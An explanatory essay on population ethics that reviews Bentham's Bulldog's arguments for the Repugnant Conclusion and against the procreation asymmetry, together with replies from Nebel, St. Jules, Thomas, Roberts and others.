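# Bentham's Bulldog on the Repugnant Conclusion and Person-Affecting Views

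## The Repugnant Conclusion and the first posts that accept it

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that studies choices affecting how many people will ever live and who they will be. Most of its standard problems go back to the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit, who asked in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) whether a larger population could make up for a lower quality of life.

On the simplest theory, the total view, the answer is yes. On this view, one population is better than another exactly when its total welfare is greater. Welfare is how well a life goes for the person living it. It is positive for lives worth living, negative for lives worse than nothing, and zero at the boundary. A world with twice as many people as another, each a little more than half as well off, has more total welfare and is therefore better on this view.

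The total view puts no limit on this trade, so for any population of very happy people, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion and compared it to finding the greatest mass of milk in a heap of bottles that hold one drop each. He started with at least ten billion people who had a very high quality of life, and imagined the much larger population living uniformly drab lives with very little happiness. He found the conclusion very hard to accept and looked for a theory that would avoid it.

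One way to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion is to deny that adding happy people makes the world better. Parfit attributes this idea to Jan Narveson, who held that happiness is good because it is good for people. It is therefore good to make people happy, but morally neutral to create more people who would be happy. Philosophers call such views person-affecting. On these views, we have no reason to create a person just because that person's life would go well. They appeal to people who share two common judgements. Parfit imagines a couple who could have a child with a life well worth living, at no net burden to anybody else, and a woman who knows that any child she has will live a few years in pain that nobody can wholly relieve. It seems plainly wrong to conceive the suffering child, yet many people think the couple have no moral reason to have the happy one. This is the procreation asymmetry,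 the claim that we have reason not to create miserable people but no reason to create happy ones for their own sake.

Matthew Adelstein, who writes the Substack newsletter Bentham's Bulldog, rejects the asymmetry and accepts the Repugnant Conclusion. He was already writing it as a philosophy sophomore at the University of Michigan, when the commentator Richard Hanania interviewed him. He has since graduated, and from February to July 2026 he was a visiting scholar at a research organisation, according to Forethought's *Matthew Adelstein* profile. His case is spread across a set of posts written over several years, a 2024 paper in the journal *Utilitas* and two later essays.

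Many of the early posts reply to Michael Huemer, who rejects utilitarianism, the theory that we should do whatever produces the most welfare overall, but agrees with Adelstein in accepting the Repugnant Conclusion. Huemer's *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008) defends the conclusion at length. The two differ over method. In *All My Writings On Utilitarianism*, Adelstein holds that intuitions about general principles are often more reliable than intuitions about particular cases, given that people once found slavery and torture acceptable. He thinks that rejecting utilitarianism for its odd results is like rejecting economics because demand curves imply that rent control causes shortages. His fullest early defence of the Repugnant Conclusion is *Utilitarianism wins outright part 8*, which gives three main arguments and proposes renaming it the "nice and pleasant conclusion".

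### Shorter lives, more people

Adelstein begins with one extremely happy person who lives for 1,000 years. He says it would surely be better to have 100 people with great lives of 999 years each, and better still to have 100,000 people living 998 years. Total person-years rise from 1,000 to 99,900 to 99.8 million, because each trade shortens lives by about a thousandth and multiplies the population by at least 100. After enough trades, perhaps 10^100 people live for a day each, and further trades shorten the lives to hours and then minutes. If every trade is an improvement, the vast population living for minutes is better than the one person with a millennium of bliss.

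Adelstein argues that anyone who refuses has to set a cutoff somewhere. If the cutoff is one hour, then no number of people enjoying 59 minutes could matter as much as one person's one-in-a-billion chance of enjoying an hour.

Adelstein's argument leaves a gap because it shortens the lives but keeps them blissful, whereas the lives Parfit describes are drab throughout. Huemer offers a way to close it. Suppose that a music video and a cucumber sandwich each put somebody at welfare level 10 for five minutes. Enjoying them together means level 20 for five minutes, and enjoying them one after the other means level 10 for ten. It is hard to see why spreading them out would be worse. If it isn't, a proportionate gain in duration can make up for a loss of intensity, and Huemer argues in the same way that a larger number of people can make up for a loss of duration.

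The chain of trades also needs transitivity, the principle that whenever A beats B and B beats C, A must beat C as well. Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin deny this, so they can grant that each small trade is an improvement and still hold that the last population is worse than the first. Huemer answers with a money pump, in which somebody who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A pays a little for each swap and ends up with what she had at the start, but less money. He also gives an argument that involves no trading. Take four unrelated goods, with A better than B, B better than C, C better than D, and D better than A. A and C together are better than B and D together, since A is better than B and C is better than D. But B and D together are also better than A and C together, since B is better than C and D is better than A. Two outcomes cannot each be better than the other, so denying transitivity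 looks like a difficult way to resist the Repugnant Conclusion.

A critic could instead put a ceiling on the value of small goods. If each extra short life adds less value than the one before, the total value of such lives may have a limit, and at some point in the chain the next population will not be better, however large it is. Huemer objects that diminishing value usually has an explanation, and he finds none here. A thirteenth visit to Paris is worth less than the first because the visitor enjoys it less or learns less from it, but an extra unit of enjoyment always contains the same amount of enjoyment. He also imagines a package of one person at welfare level −10 and a million people at +10, which seems good, or at least not bad. If the harm grows in proportion to the number of packages while the benefit levels off, enough identical packages will be bad together, even though each seemed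 acceptable alone.

The remaining option is to rank some goods above any amount of others. Parfit took it in later work, suggesting that no quantity of lesser goods could make up for the loss of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music. Adelstein replies with another chain, which runs from true love to slightly less intense love, down to one-minute flings and finally to lizards basking in the sun. He says that no item in the chain is infinitely better than the next. This is a real difficulty for the ranking, but its defenders don't need to claim that any item is infinitely better. Nebel (2022) explains in *Totalism without Repugnance* that one good can outrank any amount of another without having infinite value. Ranking an hour of bliss above any number of 59-minute spans doesn't settle how much a tiny chance of an hour is worth, so Adelstein's one-in-a-billion comparison needs a further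 premise about risk. Nebel concedes, however, that risk is the most serious problem for rankings of this kind.

### One person against seven billion

*Utilitarianism wins outright part 8* also gives a much shorter argument. Adelstein says most of us would agree that 7 billion barely happy people are better than one very happy person. Repeating that comparison a trillion times implies that 7 × 10^21 barely happy people are better than a trillion very happy ones.

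Nebel proves the general result, though the multiplication may look like a trick. The proof assumes transitivity and separability, the principle that the comparison between two populations does not depend on who else exists.

The argument starts with the claim that 7 billion barely happy people are better than one very happy person. Adding 7 billion barely happy people to each side gives the result that 14 billion barely happy people are better than 7 billion of them plus one very happy person. Adding one very happy person to each side of the original claim gives the result that 7 billion barely happy people plus one very happy person are better than two very happy people. By transitivity, 14 billion barely happy people are better than two very happy people. Repeating these steps shows that enough barely happy people are better than three very happy people, then four, and eventually a trillion.

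Adelstein defends separability by imagining that we discover many happy aliens we can never interact with. He says it would be strange if this discovery changed how good it is to create people at various levels of happiness here. Parfit made a similar point about the past, arguing that research in Egyptology cannot bear on whether to have children. These cases are persuasive, and Nebel accepts separability for much the same reason.

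The example of the aliens cannot support the starting claim. Nebel reasons in the opposite direction. He thinks that some number of excellent lives is not worse than any number of barely good ones, and he infers that even one excellent life is not worse than 7 billion barely good ones. Many readers will find that hard to accept, though their reaction may be partly about things other than welfare. A world with one inhabitant has no companionship and no next generation. Someone who recoils from that world might not recoil in the same way from a society of a trillion flourishing people, and the argument works only if the reader sets aside companionship and future generations from the start.

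### Three worlds

Adelstein's third argument is a proof that he quotes from Huemer, who adapted it from Parfit. It compares three worlds.

| World | People and welfare levels | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million at 100 | 100 million | 100 |
| A+ | the same 1 million at 101, plus 99 million at 1 | 200 million | 2 |
| Z | all 100 million at 3 | 300 million | 3 |

A+ is better than A by the Benign Addition Principle: raising everyone's welfare and adding people whose lives are worth living makes a world better. Z is better than A+ by Non-anti-egalitarianism, the principle that if two worlds contain the same people, the one with a higher total, a higher average and a more equal distribution of welfare is better. By transitivity, Z is better than A. Huemer adds that the proof can be rebuilt for any Z whose total is even slightly greater than A's, which he takes as a reason to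 accept the total view itself.

Huemer improved on Parfit's version by giving the original million an extra unit of welfare. Parfit added the new people and left everybody else as they were, so he could say that A+ is not worse than A, but also neither better nor equally good. That reply is much less attractive once the original people gain. A+ is then better for the people who exist either way, so it no longer matters whether the welfare of the 99 million counts. A person-affecting theorist can accept both comparisons and still insist that Z is worse than A, because it is worse for the original million and better for nobody, but this again means rejecting transitivity.

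John Q (2023) raises a more basic objection in *Against the Repugnant Conclusion*. He regards utility as a theoretical construct for comparing ways of distributing resources, not a quantity in people's heads that anyone could measure and add up. If he is right, the figures of 100, 200 and 300 million are not totals of anything. This mainly affects the step from A+ to Z, which relies on totals and averages. The step from A to A+ needs only the judgement that some people gain and others have lives worth living.

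Adelstein also lists five axioms from Gustaf Arrhenius that together imply the conclusion, and he calls three of them obvious. At least one deserves more care. It states that if adding some people who are worse off than the existing population is bad, then adding more people who are worse off still is at least as bad. Adelstein's example uses people at welfare levels of −4 and −8, so it does not test the case where the added people have good lives that are worse than those of the existing population.

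### Keeping the total view without the conclusion

Nebel tries to keep the total view while escaping all of these arguments. He describes each life with two numbers, one for its important goods, which might include friendship, knowledge and virtue, and one for its trivial goods, such as mild sensory pleasure. A life barely worth living scores zero for important goods and a little for trivial ones. We can still add up lives by summing each number separately, but the sums are compared differently.

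If one population leads another on important goods by more than a threshold, Δ, it is better no matter how far behind it is on trivial goods. A smaller lead can still outweigh a deficit in trivial goods, but only if the ratio of the lead to the deficit is greater than Δ/δ, where δ is a second threshold measured in trivial goods. When neither population meets either condition, they are incomparable, which means that neither is better and they are not equally good. A small improvement to one therefore need not make it better than the other.

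Suppose Δ is 10, δ is 1,000, an excellent life has one unit of important goods, and a mediocre life has one unit of trivial goods. Eleven excellent lives are better than any number of mediocre ones. One excellent life is better than 99 mediocre lives, since 1/99 is greater than 1/100, but it is incomparable with 101 or a trillion. No number of mediocre lives is better than one excellent life.

On this view, the claim about one person and 7 billion is false. The step from A+ to Z can also fail. If the fortunate million in A+ enjoy important goods and nobody in Z does, Z no longer has the greater sum, so Non-anti-egalitarianism does not apply.

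Chains of small steps are a harder problem for Nebel. In any series of lives running from excellent down to mediocre, he has to accept that some life cannot be outweighed by any number of the nearly identical lives just below it. He answers that this is an instance of the ancient puzzle about heaps of sand. Some lives are excellent and others are not, but the boundary between them is vague, and a sharp one seems incredible wherever anyone draws it. The reply is reasonable, though it makes a great deal of value depend on a vague boundary. Adelstein could not use it without changing his theory, because he measures value in enjoyment and denies that any pleasure outranks the rest. Nebel has since developed serious doubts about whether incomparable values are possible.

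### Rival theories and the charge of bias

Much of *Utilitarianism wins outright part 8* attacks the alternatives to the total view, often with Huemer's examples. Adelstein objects that on the average view, which ranks worlds by average welfare, a 0.001 per cent chance of being the only mind in existence should make us nearly egoists. The arithmetic supports him. Given that chance, a gain of 50 units for me would raise the expected average by 0.0005, and in a world of 8 billion, 80,000 people would each need the same gain to match that. The average view also favours adding tormented people to a world whose inhabitants suffer even more. Critical-level views count a life as an improvement only if its welfare exceeds some positive threshold, say 10. If lives below the threshold are neutral, it makes no difference whether a million new people live at level 9 or at level 0. If they are bad, creating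 enough people at level 8 would be the worst act in history. On variable-value views, extra lives matter less as the population grows, so the worth of a child depends on how many ancient Egyptians there were. For large populations, these views also share the faults of the average view. These are serious objections, and they support the total view if nothing better is available, but they do not apply to Nebel's theory, which keeps both sums and separability.

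Adelstein then argues that the intuition against the Repugnant Conclusion is biased, chiefly because people are bad at conceiving of large numbers. Huemer illustrates this well with a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick. Folded in half fifty times, it would be about 18 million miles thick, but most people guess less than a hundred feet. We similarly fail to feel the difference between a million slightly good lives and a billion, so our reaction to Z depends on average welfare and hardly at all on population size. This weakens the intuition as evidence, but it doesn't show that the numbers matter as much as the total view requires, and it applies equally to any confident verdict about 10^100 people living for a day. A defender of the conclusion does better to rely on general principles and on comparisons between small groups.

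Some defenders add that we underrate lives barely worth living, and that prosperous people may themselves have such lives. Nebel points out that this is awkward for the total view, which also implies the mirror image of the Repugnant Conclusion, that enough lives just below the level worth living are worse than any given number of horrible ones. If affluent Westerners have lives barely worth living, then a large enough number of people only slightly worse off would be worse than billions of people tortured all their lives.

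### The Very Repugnant Conclusion

The Very Repugnant Conclusion, a harder test, is that for any population of wonderful lives, it would be better to have many lives of torment together with enough lives barely worth living. *The train to crazy town*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, challenges utilitarians to explain how, if each slightly good life has some positive value, they can deny that enough of these lives compensate for creating people in agony.

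On the total view, enough lives barely worth living can outweigh a million lives of torment. World A, with a million people at 100, has a total of 100 million. A world with a million people at −100 and 201 million people at +1 has a total of 101 million, so on the total view it is better than A. Adelstein does not discuss this result in his post, but he is committed to it because he endorses the total view. None of his three arguments includes a life below zero, so a reader could find each of them convincing and still balk at this result.

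Some critics conclude that goods cannot offset suffering at all. On what they call minimalist views, welfare is the absence of things such as suffering or frustration. A happy life therefore cannot make up for somebody else's torment, and neither repugnant conclusion follows. But if small reductions in suffering add up, these views imply that it can be better to create many terrible lives in order to spare each member of a sufficiently vast population a slight discomfort. Defenders reply that this at least relieves somebody's burden, whereas the total view accepts torment in exchange for pleasures that nobody was missing. That reply will not persuade people who think a happy life is worth having for its own sake. Nebel's theory also avoids the Very Repugnant Conclusion, provided that lives of torment are bad in the respect that his theory treats as important.

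### The statement by 29 researchers

In 2021 a group of 29 philosophers, economists and other researchers, including Zuber and Venkatesh, published *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, a short joint statement in *Utilitas*. They agreed that a theory can be minimally adequate even if it entails the conclusion, and that avoiding the conclusion should no longer be the central goal of research in population ethics. They did not endorse the conclusion or the total view. Some of them regard the impossibility proofs as strong arguments for it, while others think the conclusion may be ill-defined, because the notion of a life worth living may be unclear outside a specific context.

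When Spears (2021), one of the signatories, announced the statement online, one commenter accepted every claim in it but thought philosophers should argue with one another instead of signing petitions. Another thought it contained too little argument and felt slightly like social pressure. The signatures do show that many specialists no longer automatically reject a theory because it implies the Repugnant Conclusion, but they don't support Adelstein's stronger claim that accepting the conclusion is "a demand of rationality".

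Zuber and colleagues report that by the end of his career Parfit had come to call his earlier reasoning a mistake, because he thought nobody can justifiably reject a strong argument merely by claiming that its conclusion is implausible. They add that he might never have agreed with their statement.

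## The 2024 sequence argument against the procreation asymmetry

Someone with person-affecting sympathies can accept both comparisons in Huemer's three-world proof and escape its conclusion by giving up transitivity. Adelstein (2024) challenges those sympathies directly in *The Sequence Argument Against the Procreation Asymmetry*, published in *Utilitas* in November 2024. He argues against the asymmetry's claim that we have no reason at all to create happy people for their own sake. He does not try to show that anyone has a duty to have children, since other reasons can outweigh the reason to create happy people.

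He also doubts that the asymmetry is as intuitive as people often assume. He borrows an example from the philosopher Theron Pummer, who imagined a button that would fill several lush planets with billions of happy people, whose descendants would also be happy, without making anyone worse off. Pummer thought it would be wrong not to press the button, though he now defends the asymmetry.

### Two buttons

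Button one creates a happy person who will live to 70, and gives a 70-year-old stranger one extra year of life. Button two, which works only after button one has been pressed, cancels the stranger's extra year and lets the new person live to 90.

| Buttons pressed | Stranger | New person |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | no change | never exists |
| One only | gains a year | lives to 70 |
| One, then two | no change | lives to 90 |

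Adelstein needs three premises. The first, Generative Improvement, is that even if button two will be available afterwards, we should press button one, since it makes an existing person better off and creates somebody with a good life. The second, Modification Improvement, is that we should then press button two, because the new person gains many times what the stranger loses. The third, Sequential Desirability, is that if we should press a series of buttons, we should also press any single button with the same effects.

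Now suppose a single button does what the other two do together. It creates a person who lives to 90 and leaves the stranger unaffected. The three premises imply that we should press it, so we have some reason to create a happy person.

Modification Improvement is the hardest of the three to deny. By the time the choice arises, the new person is certain to exist, and 20 more years for one's own child matter more than one more year for a stranger. Adelstein restates the case in his December 2025 essay *It's Good To Create Happy People*. In this version, a vial of medicine could give either 3 more months to Bob or 20 more years to Frank, the new person. Bob doesn't have the vial yet, so giving it to Frank takes nothing away from him. Adelstein then supposes that you have forgotten whether Frank was created by button one or already existed. It would be odd if you had to look up his origins before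 deciding who should get the medicine.

To support Sequential Desirability, he uses Huemer's principle that whether an act is permissible cannot depend on whether we count it as one act or two. He imagines that the single button works by lowering a paperclip onto the other two buttons. It would be strange if we should press both buttons by hand but should not use the paperclip. A defender of the asymmetry who rejects the principle would still have to accept the awkward conclusion that we should carry out a series of actions whose only result is one more happy person.

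### A version without choices, and weaker premises

Adelstein also gives an axiological version, about which outcomes are better, and credits John Broome with a similar argument. This version does not need Sequential Desirability. The world is better if somebody presses button one than if nobody presses anything, and better still if somebody then presses button two. By transitivity, the world with both presses is better than the world with neither, and the only difference between them is an extra happy person.

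The 2025 essay offers people who doubt transitivity a weaker principle, which Adelstein calls short extreme transitivity. It applies only to comparisons of three outcomes in which each step is a vast improvement. The usual counterexamples to transitivity involve long chains of small steps, but the buttons involve only two steps, and Adelstein can make each as large as he likes.

He weakens the other premises in the same way. The "Extreme" version of Generative Improvement requires only that button one would be worth pressing if it gave an existing person a large enough benefit. In *I Have A New Paper Out Arguing Against The Asymmetry*, the post announcing the paper, Bentham's Bulldog (2024) suggests curing somebody's terminal illness. Extreme Modification Improvement likewise requires only that redirecting the benefit would be justified if the new person's gain were large enough, perhaps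 a million times larger. If both are true, we have reason to create at least some extremely happy people, so the asymmetry is false as a general claim.

### From very happy people to costly ones

The second half of the paper relies on stronger premises. One is Deontic Modal Pareto, the principle that we should do anything that makes some people's lives better and nobody's worse. Another is that we should benefit our own future child, who is certain to exist, rather than a stranger whenever the child would benefit more.

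Adelstein uses three buttons to extend the argument from people who never suffer to anyone whose life is good on balance. The first button creates a person with one unit of happiness, about as much as a nice holiday provides, and gives an existing person one unit too. The second cancels the existing person's unit and gives the new person two more. The third adds 46 units of happiness and 45 of suffering to the new person's life, which benefits her on balance and harms nobody else. She ends with 49 units of happiness and 45 of suffering. Other numbers would give the same result for any life with more happiness than suffering. Adelstein defines the units so that one of happiness benefits a person as much as one of suffering harms her. Anyone who thinks that no amount of pleasure makes up for real agony will object to this definition.

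Adelstein then argues that creating a person can be worth a heavy sacrifice. He adds the premise that we have most reason to endure some suffering if it spares our child a greater amount, although morality may not require it. Suppose a parent creates someone with 50 units of happiness and 49.9 of suffering, and then takes on 39 units of suffering to relieve the child of 40. The child ends up with 50 units of happiness and 9.9 of suffering, a net welfare of 40.1, and the parent has suffered 39. He concludes that a parent has reason to create any child whose net welfare exceeds the parent's sacrifice. He admits that many people would compare this to giving up your life to save somebody else's leg.

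In the announcement post, Bentham's Bulldog adds an argument that he thought of too late for the paper. Its premises are that it is good to create a person with half a unit of welfare, and that it is better to give that person another 50.5 units than to give a stranger 50. He infers that it is better to create a person with 51 units than to give a stranger 50. The inference relies on the principle that if A is better than B, and C is good, then doing A and C is better than doing B alone. This is plausible when A and C are independent, as when somebody gives away $100 and also helps an old lady across the road. Here they are not, because nobody can give the new person 50.5 units without creating her first. A person-affecting theorist can say that this benefit counts fully only once the person is certain to exist.

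### The route to the Repugnant Conclusion

If it is worth creating somebody whenever the new person gains more than existing people lose, doing so repeatedly leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. In an example with invented numbers, one person at welfare level 100 creates 99 people at level 2, one after another, and loses 1 unit each time. She ends at level 1. Each step adds more welfare than it removes, and the total rises from 100 to 199, but everybody now has a life barely worth living. If each person in a very happy population of 10 billion at level 100 did the same, the result would be a trillion people at levels 1 and 2.

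Adelstein points out that a much stricter limit on sacrifice would not prevent this. If each loss were capped at 1 per cent of the new person's welfare, the person in the illustration would lose only 0.02 units each time but would still reach level 1 after creating 4,950 people.

This route to the Repugnant Conclusion needs the strong premises in full. Even a life at level 2 has to be worth creating, and existing people have to be willing to sacrifice something for it. The route also needs a premise linking reasons to value, since the Repugnant Conclusion is about which population is better and most of Adelstein's premises are about what people should do. He is happy to accept the conclusion, but he says readers who aren't can hold that we have some moral reason not to create people whose lives are barely good, keep the Extreme premises, and still reject the asymmetry.

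He describes a problem with this response in the announcement post. Let X be the lowest welfare level at which creating a person is good. Then it is good to create a person at X + V whenever the resulting loss of welfare is less than V. Repeating this step leads to an enormous population with welfare just above X. If X is high, few people would find that population repugnant, but anyone who gives this response then holds something close to a critical-level view and has to answer the objections to such views.

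On the forum LessWrong, where the post appeared as *I have a new paper out arguing against the asymmetry*, one reader complained that the argument only repeats the old paradox in more detail, and quoted Robert Nozick's remark that one must also disarm the opposing argument. The complaint is fair to the second half of the paper but not to the first, which a reader can accept without accepting the Repugnant Conclusion. Another commenter took roughly that position. He would press the buttons today, but he might want each planet to have one vibrant civilisation and think that cramming in more people beyond that makes things worse.

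### Incomparability and a ceiling on welfare

Some defenders of the asymmetry reject Generative Improvement by saying that a world with an extra happy person is incomparable with the same world without that person. If so, an extra year for a stranger might be too small an improvement to make pressing button one better than doing nothing.

Adelstein objects that incomparability violates a principle that Cian Dorr, Jacob Nebel and Jake Zuehl call Strong Monotonicity. For example, if one person is tall and another is not, the first is taller. Helping a stranger slightly is worthwhile, and on this view creating a happy person is not, so helping the stranger should be more worthwhile. The defender of incomparability has to deny this.

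Adelstein's better answer is to fall back on the Extreme premises. If some benefit to the stranger is large enough to outweigh the incomparability, he can run the argument again starting from that benefit. To block him completely, a critic has to say that no benefit would ever be enough. Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, describes such a view, which never requires us to create extra people, however happy they would be and however much their existence would help everybody else. Thomas notes that the view is transitive and fits with expected value theory, so it is a consistent way out. But it doesn't require us to create extra people even in Adelstein's most extravagant example, in which button one would give an existing person more welfare every second than everyone in history has enjoyed put together.

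A critic could also claim that there is a limit to how well any life can go. Adelstein supposes that nobody can have more than 100,000 units of welfare, that creating a person at 10,000 is worthwhile only if existing people gain 50,000, and that we should redirect a benefit to the new person only if it becomes four times as large. The new person would then need to gain 200,000 units, which is impossible, so no such sequence is possible.

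The trick depends heavily on the factor of four. The new person begins at 10,000 and has room for another 90,000, which is 1.8 times the 50,000 that existing people would give up. If a benefit 1.8 times as large justifies redirecting it, Adelstein's argument also works under the ceiling. He also offers a case in which button one gives an existing person 70 more happy years and button two redirects them to give the new person 300. Most people would press both, and a critic who refuses needs a reason, other than the asymmetry itself, for favouring the existing person so heavily.

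### Backward induction

In a reply to the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, Michael St. Jules said that some negative utilitarians would reject the set-up because they think no state is positively good. Button one could still create a person at exactly zero, but button two could not then raise her any higher. Adelstein called this view "crazy" and observed that many negative utilitarians accept that pleasure exists. Anthony DiGiovanni replied that denying that pleasure is good is different from denying that it exists. He was right, and denying that any state is good does block the argument. But this response is of little use to most defenders of the asymmetry, because they think a happy life is good for the person living it.

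St. Jules's main objection is harder to answer. He recommends backward induction, which means predicting your later choices and taking them into account when you decide what to do now. If you know that you will press button two, pressing button one does not benefit the stranger. Your choice at the start is between doing nothing and creating a person who will live to 90, and a person-affecting view gives you no reason to prefer creating the person. St. Jules adds that people who ignore their own later choices tend to do worse and are open to exploitation, whatever their moral theory.

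Adelstein had already discussed this in the paper, calling it "perhaps the most promising way to reject the argument". He imagines a woman about to create a child by pressing a button that also helps a stranger. A friend offers to give the child 20 million times as much benefit if she withholds the gift from the stranger. She agrees that she would accept the offer, and for that reason decides not to have the child. Adelstein thinks this is plainly irrational. It can make sense to avoid an action because we expect to do something bad afterwards, but not because we expect to do something good.

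A person-affecting theorist can explain the woman's decision in the dialogue. Her only reason to press the button was to help the stranger, and the offer means the stranger will get nothing. The offer would benefit the child if one were going to exist, but on her view that is no reason to create one.

In another of Adelstein's examples, one button gives an existing person 10 units, creates somebody at 10, and makes button two available. A different button gives the existing person 8 units, creates somebody at 8, and leads to nothing further. Backward induction favours the 8-unit button, which Adelstein considers absurd because the 10-unit button is better for everyone. This does not answer St. Jules's point. If you will go on to press button two, the existing person gains nothing from the 10-unit button and would do better with the 8-unit one. Adelstein can call the choice a mistake only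 by counting the new person's later gain in favour of the 10-unit button, and the dispute is over whether that gain counts before the person is certain to exist.

Adelstein's argument is stronger when he describes how the chooser's preferences change. Before she presses anything, she would rather press button one alone than press both. Afterwards, she thinks she should press both. She learns nothing unexpected in between, so at the start she has to hope that she will later fail to do what she should. This is a real problem for the asymmetry, and Adelstein can raise it without assuming that happy lives add value.

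Gustafsson (2024), in *The Need for Merely Possible People*, shows how such a pattern can hurt the people a theory is supposed to protect. You can leave Alice as the only person, at welfare level 3, or also create Bob. If you create Bob, you then choose between Alice at 2 with Bob at 5, and Alice at 4 with Bob at 1. Suppose you maximise total welfare but count only people who actually exist. Once Bob is certain to exist, you would choose the first option because its total is higher. You foresee this, so for Alice's sake you do not create him, and she gets 3. But she could have had 4 if you had created Bob and then chosen the second option. Gustafsson's target is a specific theory that differs slightly from St. Jules's position, but the two-button case is similar. Stopping after button one would help the stranger and harm nobody, yet backward induction permits you to press neither button.

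A little uncertainty about whether button two will work does not rescue Adelstein's argument either. If there is a one-in-ten chance that button two will jam, button one gives the stranger a tenth of a year in expectation, and a person-affecting chooser may well press it. But a single button with the same effects would give the stranger the same chance of a year, and the chooser's reason to press it would disappear as that chance shrank to zero.

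### Choosing and ranking

Backward induction doesn't answer the axiological version of the argument, because that version involves no choices. Adelstein made this point to St. Jules, who replied that no single ranking of outcomes holds regardless of which options are available.

Thomas takes another approach. He agrees that "better than" is transitive but denies that "ought to choose" is. In his example, Adam can be alone at level 100, at 105 with two other people also at 105, or at 95 with those two at 125. We ought to choose the second option over the first, since it helps Adam and the new people have good lives. We ought to choose the third over the second, since the same people exist and are better off on average. Yet between the first and the third, we may choose the first, because it is better for Adam and we have no obligation to create the others. If Thomas is right, Sequential Desirability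 is false, since two steps, each of which we ought to take, can add up to a change that we need not make. St. Jules similarly said that he did not find it very counterintuitive to deny the principle for person-affecting reasons.

Adelstein thinks it would be strange if the world were better with an extra happy person in it and this gave us no reason to create one. But Thomas's asymmetry is only the claim that creating happy people is permissible and not required, which is weaker than the claim that we have no reason to create them. Pummer makes this difference explicit in *Future Suffering and the Non Identity Problem*. He now thinks the happiness in a new life gives us a permitting reason to create it, which can help make the act permissible, but no requiring reason. Someone who holds this view can accept that we have "some reason" to create happy people and keep most of what made the asymmetry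 attractive.

This compromise is harder to defend against the 2025 essay. Adelstein argues there that we are presumably required to press each of the two buttons, so we are also required to press a single button that just creates a happy person. Pummer and Thomas cannot accept that conclusion, so they have to reject one of the steps.

In a conference talk in July 2026, Nakamura (2026) also compared judgements made before and after a person exists, but to defend the asymmetry. Nakamura evaluated actions partly from the standpoint of the world before anyone acts, and required that standpoint to be consistent with the later one. Creating a miserable person fails this test because the act looks wrong once the person exists, while declining to create a happy person passes. Adelstein's second button is a difficult case for any theory of this kind, since pressing it looks pointless or worse beforehand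 and obligatory afterwards.

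## The 2025 case against person-affecting views, and the replies

The sequence argument is one of thirteen objections that Adelstein lists at the end of *It's Good To Create Happy People*. He starts the essay with the reasoning that makes person-affecting views attractive. On this reasoning, an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody. Existing cannot make a person better off, because she would have had no level of welfare if she had never existed. So creating a happy person does not make the world better.

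Adelstein replies that parallel reasoning would excuse terrible acts. If an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and nobody can be worse off for existing, then a machine that creates babies over a furnace is not bad. Bringing somebody back from the dead would also do no good, at least if the dead do not exist. He traces the mistake to the phrase "better off". If people can be better off in one outcome than in another only when they exist in both, an outcome can be good without making anybody better off. If they do not have to exist in both, happy people are better off for existing.

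Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as EJT, makes a similar point in *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views* (2024). He notes that a defender could say existing can be worse for somebody than never existing, but cannot be better. The furnace would then be wrong, but the defender would have to explain why existence can be worse and not better.

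Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, offers an explanation in reply to similar arguments by Jeff McMahan. She accepts that existing can be better for a person than never existing, so she rejects a premise that Adelstein attacks. She keeps the asymmetry by holding that a loss counts against a world only if the person who suffers it exists in that world at some time. A miserable child exists in the world where she suffers, so her misery counts against it. A child who would have been happy but is never conceived misses out on a good life, but only in a world that never contains her, so her loss there has no moral weight.

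This deals with the furnace case, but it relies on a distinction that Adelstein has no reason to grant. Roberts supports the distinction by imagining that she is holding a kitten. She doesn't think that creating twenty happy kittens would make up for abandoning it. Most people would agree, but they might think only that a missing life counts for much less than a ruined one. Roberts answers that anyone who says this should provide an exchange rate. That is a fair demand, but many moral trade-offs lack a precise rate, and we don't conclude that one side counts for nothing.

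### Why creating a happy person cannot simply be neutral

Adelstein next attacks Narveson's claim that creating happy people is neutral. Neutral things normally have no value, so it is hard to see how one neutral act could be better than another. But it is clearly better to create Bob at welfare level 100 than at level 10. Adelstein develops the problem with three outcomes.

| Outcome | Bob | Jane | Janice |
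|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | never exists |

A is better than B, because the same people exist in both and A has a higher total and more equality. B is better than C, because Jane gains a unit and adding Janice is supposed to be neutral. By transitivity, A is better than C. But the only difference between A and C is that A also contains Janice with a good life, so adding her is not neutral.

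Neutrality may also imply anti-natalism, the view that having children is wrong or makes the world worse. Some children in every generation have miserable lives. If those lives make the world worse and happy lives add nothing, having children is bad overall, and it would be good to hasten extinction even if almost everybody born would flourish. Few defenders of the asymmetry want to accept anti-natalism.

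Roberts keeps a restricted form of neutrality, on which adding a happy person is neutral provided that no available outcome is better for that person. In B, Janice is at 1 when she could have been at 3, so the condition isn't met and her loss of two units counts against B. In A and C, Jane is at 3 when she could have been at 4, so her loss of one unit counts equally against both. The natural result is that A and C are equally good and B is worse than both, which involves no contradiction. However, if A were not available, Janice would lose nothing in B, and B would be better than C. Roberts therefore has to let the comparison between two outcomes depend on which other outcomes are available.

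### Incomparability and the cancelled gain

According to Adelstein, defenders usually appeal to incomparability, as some of them also do against the sequence argument. If A and C are incomparable, they need not be equal, and the contradiction disappears. But then B can't be better than C, because that would make A better than C too. The reply therefore implies that adding Janice cancels the value of Jane's gain in B, even though Janice has a life worth living and nobody is worse off.

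Thornley gives a much larger version, which he credits to Tomi Francis. A hundred people exist at level 40. We could add ten billion people and put everybody at 41, or add the ten billion at 100 and leave the original hundred at 40. The second option is better than the first, so if the second is incomparable with adding nobody, the first cannot be better than adding nobody, even though all hundred existing people would gain and ten billion more would have good lives.

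Adelstein has two further complaints about incomparability. First, it usually arises when different kinds of goods compete, as in a choice between two careers, whereas on a person-affecting view nothing seems to be at stake for a person who might never exist. Second, a large enough improvement usually ends it. If two jobs are incomparable and one becomes vastly better, it will beat the other. But creating Tim is supposed to be incomparable with creating nobody whether he would be at level 10 or level one trillion.

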